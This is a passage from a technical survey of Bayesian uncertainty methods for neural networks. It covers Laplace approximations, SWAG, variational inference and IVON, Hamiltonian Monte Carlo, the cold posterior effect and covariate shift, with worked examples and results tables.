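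They recommend KFAC on the last layer as the default for a network that is already trained. It usually did better than treating all the weights as uncertain, and it adds almost no computation to a prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg report that most practical Laplace variants use only the last layer. Last-layer Laplace treats the features computed by the earlier layers as certain, so if those layers map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, both images get the same uncertainty.

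### Predicting with a linearised network

Drawing weights from the Gaussian, running each sampled network and averaging the predictions is the obvious approach, but it can fail badly with the GGN. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) trained a network with 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled from its Laplace approximation gave 21.7%.

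They illustrate the cause with a model with only two weights, a slope and a shift. The data change from class 0 to class 1 as the input increases, so the true posterior is lopsided and contains only positive slopes. The Gaussian is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. Networks sampled with negative slopes predict the classes the wrong way round, which makes the average prediction less certain even where the data are clear.

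Their solution follows from what the GGN omits. Dropping the network's second derivatives amounts to assuming that its outputs are a linear function of its weights, so predictions should make the same assumption:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)\,(w - w^*)$$

This function is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the image $x$. Weights sampled far from $w^*$ therefore extend the local trend and cannot produce arbitrary behaviour. With this function, the same Gaussian gave 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its expected calibration error was 0.084, worse than the MAP network's 0.066, but detection of images from another dataset improved from 0.792 to 0.843.

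A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so the linearized network's raw outputs, called logits, are Gaussian with mean $f(x, w^*)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. For last-layer Laplace, the logits are already linear in the uncertain weights, so the linearization involves no approximation.

### A worked binary prediction

In a two-class problem there is one logit $z$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. If the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the model average is the average of $\sigma(z)$ over that Gaussian. This has no exact formula, but replacing the sigmoid with the similarly shaped probit function gives a close approximation:

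$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

Suppose a melanoma classifier gives a lesion a logit of 3. The MAP network's probability is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. If the Laplace approximation gives that logit a variance of 4, the logit is divided by $\sqrt{1 + 1.571} = 1.603$ and shrinks to 1.87, so the probability falls to 0.87.

| Variance of the logit | Shrunken logit | Probability |
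|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The probability approaches 0.5 but never crosses it, so in a two-class problem the formula changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, divides every logit by one constant fitted on held-out data. The Laplace divisor varies by image, so two lesions with the same logit can get different probabilities.

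With more than two classes, the usual extension shrinks each logit by its own variance and ignores the correlations between logits. Daxberger and colleagues found this the best balance of quality and computation for last-layer Laplace. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, found it considerably worse than sampling the logits when they treated weights in many layers as uncertain, and suspected that the missing correlations were the cause. Sampling logits takes little computation because it requires no further passes through the network. It also gives the separate predictions needed to calculate mutual information, whereas the extension gives only an averaged probability.

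### Setting the prior precision

In any direction where the data contribute no curvature, the variance is $1/\lambda$. If such directions account for most of a logit's variance, dividing $\lambda$ by four multiplies that variance by about four, and the probability in the example drops from 0.87 to 0.75. A very large $\lambda$ gives nearly the same predictions as the MAP network, while a very small one makes every prediction uncertain.

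One common approach is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out labels the highest likelihood. Daxberger and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that this tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers because the held-out data contain none. Adding some foreign images and rewarding high entropy on them counters this, but requires choosing which ones to use.

The other approach uses the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. It is the denominator in Bayes' theorem, and the Laplace approximation gives an estimate of it, with $P$ the number of weights:

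$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid w^*) + \log p(w^*) + \tfrac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \det H$$

This estimate is low if the prior is so wide that most of its probability falls on weights that fit the data badly, or so narrow that the trained weights are improbable. Maximising it needs no held-out data, which helps when labels are scarce, but the result depends on how well the Gaussian approximates the posterior.

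*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* notes that the trained weights are the peak of the posterior only if the weight decay used in training matches the prior. Tuning $\lambda$ after training usually breaks that match, but practitioners accept the inconsistency because tuning improves the predictions.

Another difficulty is that different weights can represent the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes no prediction, but it changes the curvature with respect to those weights, so the same $\lambda$ gives the two versions different uncertainty. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that this dependence on how the weights are scaled can make the Laplace approximation unstable in practice.

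### Large pretrained models and low-rank adapters

Many users now adapt a large pretrained model instead of training their own. A low-rank adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 adapter, training adjusts 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation only to these adapter weights. Their language model, LLaMA2-7B, has seven billion weights, but its adapters have about six million. They used KFAC, compressed its larger factors, set the prior precision by marginal likelihood and predicted with the linearised model.

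On a small set of two-choice common-sense questions, ordinary fine-tuning had an expected calibration error of 31.2%. An ensemble of three adapters reduced this to 24.7%, Laplace on the last layer to 22.8%, and Laplace on all the adapter weights to 2.1%. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 68% throughout. The last-layer default that worked well for image classifiers was far from sufficient here. A diagonal approximation did not consistently improve results either.

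Much of the gain disappears when held-out data is available for temperature scaling. When Yang and colleagues reserved a fifth of the training set for tuning, temperature scaling had an error of 12.8% on the same questions, compared with 7.8% for Laplace. On a set of difficult science questions, temperature scaling did better, with an error of 4.6% compared with 7.5% for Laplace.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared adapter methods on newer models that process text and images. Their results were less favourable to Laplace, which performed inconsistently across datasets. It did poorly when the model began with ten labelled examples and requested ten more at a time, and they suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Bayesian methods in general helped most with small training sets, and the differences between all methods shrank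 as the sets grew.

The two studies also measured memory use at different stages. Yang and colleagues measured fine-tuning and the curvature calculation, and report only 1–5% more memory. Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction, where Laplace used far more memory than any other method and scaled poorly to larger models. The linearised model requires the Jacobian at every new input. Computing it means backpropagating through the network at prediction time, which last-layer Laplace largely avoids.

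### SWAG

Maddox and colleagues proposed SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, as a way to fit a Gaussian without computing curvature. It builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights that training passes through and uses the result as a single network. SWAG also records how much those weights vary:

1. Start from a trained network and continue stochastic gradient descent with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions and do not settle.
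2. At regular intervals, such as once per pass through the data, update a running average of the weights, $\bar{w}$, and of their squares, $\overline{w^2}$.
3. Store the difference between the current weights and the running average. Keep the latest $K$ of these differences as the columns of a matrix $\hat{D}$.
4. At the end, compute each weight's variance as $\overline{w^2} - \bar{w}^2$ and place these values on the diagonal of a matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.
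5. Draw $S$ networks from the Gaussian, refresh their batch-normalisation statistics, and average their predictions.

If a weight takes the values 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2, its mean is 1.1 and its mean square is 1.26. Its variance is 1.26 − 1.21 = 0.05. Each sampled network is

$$\tilde{w} = \bar{w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat{D}\, z_2$$

where $z_1$ holds one standard normal random number per weight and $z_2$ holds only $K$. The first random term moves each weight independently. The second moves all the weights together along directions that training recently took, which captures correlations without a full covariance matrix. Both terms contain the variance of the weights, so the formula halves each contribution. With $K = 20$, SWAG stores 22 vectors the size of the network.

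Step 5 matters for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer using a mean and variance recorded during training. A sampled network has new weights, so its layers produce different values and the recorded statistics no longer match them. The user therefore recomputes the statistics by passing training images through each sampled network. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random tenth of the training set for each of 30 samples. Skipping this step made the predictions significantly worse on CIFAR-100.

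One might expect these weights to resemble posterior samples because gradients computed on small batches are noisy. The noise pushes the weights around and the slope of the loss pulls them back, so they vary more in directions where the loss is flatter. Under certain assumptions, one learning rate makes their distribution match the posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested this theory and found that its assumptions fail for deep networks and that the learning rate derived from it is about ten times too large to use.

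They therefore rely on direct checks. Along the main directions of the fitted Gaussian, its width closely matched the width of the valley in the loss. But stochastic gradient descent explores only a small part of weight space, so they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions. Laplace tends to overestimate it, because an unexplored flat direction receives the full prior variance.

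The learning rate in SWAG plays a similar role to the prior precision in Laplace. If it is too low, the sampled networks are nearly identical. If it is too high, late training becomes unstable and the Gaussian covers weights that fit badly. Daxberger and colleagues had to tune it separately for each dataset, and settled on 0.01 for handwritten digits and 0.002 for CIFAR-10. In their timing tests, SWAG nearly doubled the training time, and prediction with 30 samples took more than ten times as long as with a single network.

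### From one mode to several

A Gaussian has one peak, is symmetric and has straight axes, so it cannot represent a second mode, a lopsided posterior like the one in Immer and colleagues' example, or a curved valley of good solutions in weight space. Better curvature estimates do not remove these limits. A Gaussian around a single mode can still help flag unfamiliar inputs. In a two-dimensional test by Immer and colleagues, the variance of the linearised predictions grew away from the training data.

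Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG, which fits several SWAG Gaussians instead of one. The user trains $M$ networks from different random starts, runs SWAG on each, draws $S$ networks from each Gaussian and averages all $M \times S$ predictions equally. The posterior approximation is then a mixture of Gaussians, one per training run. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so five runs give 100 networks, compared with five in a deep ensemble of the same number of runs. They also tested MultiSWA, which averages only the predictions of the $M$ mean networks and needs the same computation at prediction time as a deep ensemble of $M$ networks.

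| Method | Training | Computation per prediction | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run, then curvature of the last layer | About 1 pass | 1 |
| Linearised Laplace, all weights | 1 run, then curvature of every layer | 1 pass plus derivatives | 1 |
| SWAG | 1 run with a high constant rate at the end | $S$ passes | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ passes | Up to $M$ |
| MultiSWAG | $M$ runs with a high constant rate at the end | $M \times S$ passes | Up to $M$ |

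On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial blur, MultiSWAG gave the correct labels much higher likelihood than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. Under light blur, the advantage was clearest with few runs. MultiSWA also beat deep ensembles when runs were few, so part of the gain comes from averaging weights within each run and does not require sampling.

Maddox and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 that variation within a mode and variation between modes both help. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the correct labels receive higher probabilities. One SWAG run scored 0.660, better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks at 0.692 and slightly worse than an ensemble of five at 0.648. Combining three SWAG runs gave 0.618. The ordinary ensemble of three was accurate but poorly calibrated, which suggests that SWAG scored better mainly because its confidence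 levels were more reliable.

The same extension works for Laplace. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fit a Laplace approximation to each member of an existing ensemble and combine the approximations in a weighted sum. This adds local uncertainty around each network without retraining, and takes only a little more computation and memory than the ensemble itself. For someone with only one network, Daxberger and colleagues argue that a single mode may be less limiting in practice than it seems, because predictions depend so nonlinearly on the weights that even nearby weights can give usefully different functions.

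## Variational inference, Monte Carlo sampling and the value of a closer posterior

Laplace and SWAG build a Gaussian from information that ordinary training already provides. Variational inference instead trains a distribution, adjusting its centre and width until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Monte Carlo sampling draws weights directly from the posterior, but this takes so much computation that researchers use it mainly as a reference for methods that need less of it. The reference lets them test whether a closer approximation to the posterior also gives better predictions, as much of the field assumes.

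### The variational objective

The user first chooses a family of distributions $q(w)$ that is easy to sample from, such as Gaussians. The goal is to minimise the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, but nobody can compute that directly because it contains the intractable denominator of Bayes' theorem. An identity gets around the problem:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound (ELBO)}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)$$

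The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood and the prior, and it is the negative of the objective given earlier for Monte Carlo dropout.

The expected log-likelihood is highest for distributions whose networks fit the training data, and maximising it alone would shrink $q$ to a single best-fitting network. The KL term counteracts this because it grows as $q$ moves away from the prior and is smallest when the two are equal. In the one-weight model, with the same noise and prior as before, giving a Gaussian $q$ a standard deviation of $s$ lowers the expected log-likelihood by $Ns^2/2$. The KL term contains $-\log s$, so it falls as $s$ grows, and the best compromise is $s = 1/\sqrt{N}$, which is again the exact posterior value.

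The answer is exact only because the posterior in this model belongs to the chosen family. Otherwise $q$ tends to be too narrow, because this form of the KL divergence heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability on weights that are improbable under the posterior. If two weights each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the closest Gaussian that treats them as independent gives each a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For the same reason, a single Gaussian usually fits only one mode of a posterior that has several.

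### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop is the standard variational method for neural networks. It uses a diagonal Gaussian, also called a mean-field approximation, in which every weight has its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and varies independently of the others. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a standard normal random number $\varepsilon$ for each weight and set $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$.
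2. Run a small batch of images through the network with these weights and compute the loss.
3. Add the batch's share of the KL term, which has an exact formula when both distributions are Gaussian.
4. Compute the gradients with respect to every $m$ and $\sigma$, and update both.

Writing the random weight $w$ as $m + \sigma\varepsilon$ is called the reparameterisation trick. It keeps the randomness in $\varepsilon$, so the loss becomes a differentiable function of $m$ and $\sigma$. If $m = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = -1.2$, then $w = 0.38$. If the loss has slope 2 with respect to $w$ there, its slope is 2 with respect to $m$ and $2 \times (-1.2) = -2.4$ with respect to $\sigma$. Prediction works as in SWAG, with networks drawn from the trained Gaussian.

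The method doubles the number of values to train, so a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights needs 51.2 million. The random draws also add noise to the gradients. According to Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, these difficulties and several discouraging theoretical results led many researchers to believe that variational methods must trade accuracy for better uncertainty estimates. Seligmann and colleagues report a consensus that Bayes by Backprop performs worse than deep ensembles. They add that the diagonal Gaussian may not be the cause, since earlier work found it almost as expressive in deep networks as a Gaussian with correlations.

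### Rank-1, function-space and natural-gradient methods

Rank-1 variational inference reduces the number of random quantities by using the same structure as BatchEnsemble, but placing Gaussians over the two short vectors and keeping the shared matrix fixed at its trained values. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs needs 262,144 shared weights and 2,048 means and standard deviations, compared with 524,288 values for Bayes by Backprop. Because each vector entry rescales a whole row or column, the weights in a layer vary together. The vectors are short enough to make a mixture of several Gaussians practical, which gives the method some of the variety of an ensemble.

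Different weights can give the same function, so function-space methods define closeness by the network's outputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods as directly learning an approximation to the distribution of predictions.

Natural-gradient methods keep the diagonal Gaussian but change how training updates it. A step of 0.01 in a mean is large when the standard deviation is 0.001 and negligible when it is 1, but ordinary gradient descent does not account for this difference. Natural gradients scale each step to the distribution, which for a Gaussian requires an estimate of the curvature of the loss. An earlier method, VOGN, estimated the curvature from the squared gradient of each training example. Deep learning software does not normally provide per-example gradients, and one implementation doubled the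 computation required for training.

The Improved Variational Online Newton method, or IVON, gets the curvature from the random draw itself. If the average loss has slope $g$ at the mean and curvature $h$, its slope at the sampled weight $m + \sigma\varepsilon$ is about $g + h\sigma\varepsilon$. Multiplying this slope by $\varepsilon/\sigma$ and averaging over many draws gives $h$. IVON keeps a running average of these estimates, uses it to scale the steps, and sets

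$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h + \delta)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. The variance is thus the inverse of the total curvature, as in a diagonal Laplace approximation. Laplace measures the curvature at one point after training, while IVON averages it over the region the Gaussian covers and updates it throughout. The standard deviations follow from the curvature, so IVON doesn't train them separately.

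### IVON on large networks

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with AdamW, a common optimiser, by training three versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch on about 49 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The largest version, with 773 million weights, had a perplexity on held-out text of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Training took almost the same time with both optimisers.

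On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its expected calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for SGD. These IVON results come from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the Gaussian. Using only the mean weights gave 77.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.035, so most of the improvement in calibration over SGD came from averaging, which needs 64 passes per image.

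Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with other Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network because Bayes by Backprop is hard to apply to larger ones. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single network | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
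| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| 5 IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON had the best likelihood of any method that needs one training run, but an ensemble of five ordinary networks did better. An ensemble of five IVON runs beat the ordinary ensemble on accuracy and likelihood but had a higher calibration error. IVON detected images from two other datasets about as well as SWAG and VOGN, and better than SGD.

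The method works poorly with batch normalisation, and training can become unstable if the user chooses too small a starting value for the curvature. For GPT-2, averaging over samples improved on using the mean weights only with more than eight samples.

Researchers have since used IVON beyond images and text. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (Willow, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes it alongside deep ensembles, SWAG and Laplace in models that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Seligmann and colleagues tested an earlier version of IVON on wildlife, satellite and text data and found its calibration inconsistent across datasets.

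### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Every method so far replaces the posterior with something simpler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, produces samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape and the current weights as the position of a particle on it:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Simulate its motion across the landscape in many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set at each one.
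3. Compare the particle's total energy at the end with its energy at the start. Exact motion would conserve it, so a difference reveals error in the simulation.
4. Accept the new weights with a probability that falls as this error grows. Otherwise keep the old weights for another round.

The sequence of weights is called a chain. Users discard its early part, the burn-in, because it still depends on the starting point. The long simulated path moves each sample far from the last, and the acceptance step corrects for the simulation's errors.

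Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a related method that needs less computation, adds random noise to stochastic gradient descent so that the weights don't settle at a single point. It uses small batches and skips the acceptance step, so its samples can be biased.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a ResNet-20 using 512 Google TPUs. Each sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains, discarding 50 samples and keeping 240 from each. The 870 samples required about 61 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred at most. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but steps ten times as long cut the acceptance rate from 72% to 22%.

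The table compares the results with those of methods that need less compute. "Corrupted" refers to results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. The distance columns give the total variation from the HMC predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

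| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance, clean | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 | 0.194 |

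On clean images, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks and gave the correct labels higher likelihood. It also beat the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and on a set of film reviews. These results support the case for a closer posterior, but in a restricted setting. The networks were trained without the usual data augmentation, which adds randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image, because it is unclear how the likelihood should account for such copies. In Shen and colleagues' differently configured tests, one ordinary ResNet-20 reached 91.9% accuracy, more than HMC did here.

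The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than the mean-field method did. Izmailov and colleagues use this to argue that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than some methods called Bayesian. They also state that the ensemble came closer than SGLD by total variation on clean images, but their own figures are 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, which makes SGLD slightly closer.

### Whether the sampled reference is the posterior

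No test can prove that a chain has found all the important parts of a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard diagnostic, $\hat{R}$, which compares variation across several chains with variation within each one. A value near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all of them together. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1. Some individual weights had a very large $\hat{R}$, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues consider this acceptable because users need only the predictions.

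Sharma and colleagues disagree, concluding that even this much computation does not represent the posterior faithfully. Seligmann and colleagues summarise the objection as being that different chains' predictions agree too little. On clean images, one chain chose the same class as the other two combined 94.0% of the time. The 6% disagreement is substantial, given that HMC misclassifies only about 10% of the images. On corrupted images, agreement fell to 86.0%. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, since each chain kept only 240 networks, but it still limits how finely other methods can be ranked by using HMC as the reference. The deep ensemble agreed with HMC on 91.5% of clean images, only 2.5 points below the agreement between chains.

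Sharma and colleagues also question whether approximating the posterior over all the weights is worthwhile. They compared networks in which every weight was random with networks in which only some were, using four kinds of approximation and eight datasets. Full randomness gave no systematic benefit, and partly random networks sometimes predicted better. They also prove that a large enough network with a few random biases before its last layer can represent any continuous distribution over outputs, given the input. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network, but it weakens the idea that treating fewer weights as random only saves computation.

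### The cold posterior effect

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that careful sampling from the posterior gave worse predictions than one ordinary network. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

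At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.1$ it is the posterior you would get by counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the MAP network. In the one-weight model with 100 observations, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.032.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and likelihood were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at $T = 1$, and remained better even at $T = 0.0001$. On film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues then found that many earlier papers had also sharpened their posteriors, sometimes by accident. Papers on variational inference did this by multiplying the KL term by a factor below 1, commonly between 1/10 and 1/2.

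If the prior and likelihood are right, exact Bayesian averaging should predict best on average, so a better result at low temperature suggests a fault in the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, Wenzel and colleagues' sampler closely matched HMC and $T = 1$ was best, which makes a fault in the sampler less likely.

### Augmentation, priors and curated labels

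Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect largely to data augmentation. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without it, the effect disappeared. Augmentation shows the network many versions of each image, but each image counts only once in the likelihood, so the posterior may stay too wide for the information the network has received. A lower temperature compensates by narrowing the posterior. In Izmailov and colleagues' own HMC runs on film reviews, accuracy and likelihood were best at $T = 1$.

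Another explanation is that the prior is poor. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors imply far more label noise than datasets such as CIFAR contain. If a photograph clearly shows a frog, a second person's label adds almost no information, and cooling the posterior brings the model closer to treating labels as this reliable. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of a bad prior in their tests. Every prior width they tried gave better results than ordinary training, and priors of different shapes gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews.

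Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that the likelihood is wrong because it ignores how people assembled the datasets. The labellers of CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave out doubtful images, and ImageNet required several labellers to agree. Aitchison models this by supposing that $S$ people label each image independently and that the dataset keeps only the images on which all of them agree. The probability that they all choose label $y$ is

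$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $S$ has the same effect as counting each example $S$ times. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.90. A single label favours the more confident network by a factor of 1.1. If ten labellers agree on the label, the factor is $0.904/0.349 = 2.6$. Using the ordinary likelihood on such data therefore understates the evidence. A temperature near $1/S$ corrects this only roughly, because the full model also includes the images that the curators threw away.

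Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy photographs, each labelled by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 random galaxies, and the other, curated dataset contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling the posterior reduced the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set but by only about 20% on the random set. Training on both sets used augmentation, which might explain why cooling still had some effect on the random set.

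Two further experiments used CIFAR-10. In the first, adding wrong labels to the training set made the effect disappear and eventually reverse, as the theory predicts. In the second, Aitchison trained on about 50 human labels per image instead of one, and the effect almost vanished. Using 50 labels also makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is close to cooling the posterior. Aitchison accepts this and replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels people gave.

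The explanations are compatible. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and Roth (2021) produced the effect separately with artificial curation, with augmentation and with bad priors. They did not find it in a real curated dataset, which is evidence against curation as a complete explanation. They expect no single fix. Shen and colleagues' results with IVON also show that cooling is not always necessary, since they gave the data their ordinary weight except when fine-tuning on small datasets.

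If clean labels cause even part of the effect, a temperature that works on CIFAR-10 could make a network overconfident on medical images that experts disagree about. Users would have to choose the temperature again on their own data.

### Why exact averaging can fail under covariate shift

HMC was 70.9% accurate on corrupted images, worse than every method in the table that uses less compute, and this result needs a separate explanation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied this failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC scored 44% and an ordinary MAP network 69%, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images.

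Their main example uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits on a black background. The corner pixels are zero in every training image. A weight attached to such a dead pixel always multiplies zero, so it never affects the likelihood, and its posterior is identical to its prior.

Ordinary training with weight decay pushes this weight to zero, because any other value adds to the penalty without improving the fit. Each sample from the posterior instead gives it a random value from the prior. The MAP network and the sampled networks behave alike on the training images. If noise later makes the corner pixels grey, they have no effect on the MAP network, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. With 100 dead pixels, a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a new brightness of 0.5, the input to a hidden unit changes by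 a random amount with standard deviation $0.3 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.5$.

Averaging does not cancel these errors because a network's output is not linear in its weights. In models that are linear in their weights, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction and the problem disappears. Under the linearised Laplace approximation, the grey corners should therefore widen the spread of logits without changing their mean. In a two-class problem, this would lower confidence without changing the predicted class.

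Dead pixels are an extreme case. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set, for example if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values. In convolutional networks, the condition applies to small patches of the image. They tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least made the averaged predictions much worse but hardly affected the MAP network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation harmed both about equally.

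The theory also fits the pattern across corruptions. Random noise breaks these regularities and did the most damage, while rotating or shifting the digits largely preserves them and did much less. Under artificial fog, HMC with one of the two priors tested gave averaged predictions no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ helped against some kinds of noise but made little difference overall.

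Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a MAP network in which training has pushed the unused weights towards zero. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training. It is less clear whether variational inference avoids it. Izmailov and colleagues list the mean-field method among those that work well under shift. But if a weight never affects the likelihood, its approximate posterior depends only on the KL term, which is smallest when that posterior equals the prior. A fully optimised mean-field approximation should therefore have the same problem.

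As a remedy, they propose a first-layer prior whose variance is small in directions where the training images hardly vary. Constructing it requires the images but not their labels. With this prior, HMC did about as well as deep ensembles in many of the tests, though it remained worse than a MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. HMC requires so much computation that these experiments were limited to small networks and simple datasets.

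### Cheaper methods compared with the sampled posterior

Seligmann and colleagues used the HMC samples from the earlier study to measure how closely a wider range of methods approximates the posterior's predictions. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their total variation from HMC on clean images and at three levels of corruption. SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and an early version of IVON all came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did. The single MAP network was farthest away, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer. Combining several IVON runs gave the smallest distance at every level, and MultiSWAG was a close second.

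This qualifies the argument that ensembles are the better approximation because they reach several modes. In the original HMC study, the ensemble beat a mean-field Gaussian. Seligmann and colleagues' results suggest, however, that describing the region around one solution well can matter more than reaching several solutions with one network each, although doing both gave the best results.

A method that is closer to HMC does not necessarily predict better on corrupted images. In the HMC study, adding momentum and a cyclical learning rate to SGLD reduced its distance from HMC on these images from 0.214 to 0.194, but also lowered its accuracy from 78.8% to 76.4%. The ensemble of 50 was farther from HMC than both versions of SGLD, yet its accuracy was 77.0%, about six points higher than HMC's.

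## Scoring predicted probabilities: likelihood, Brier score and calibration error

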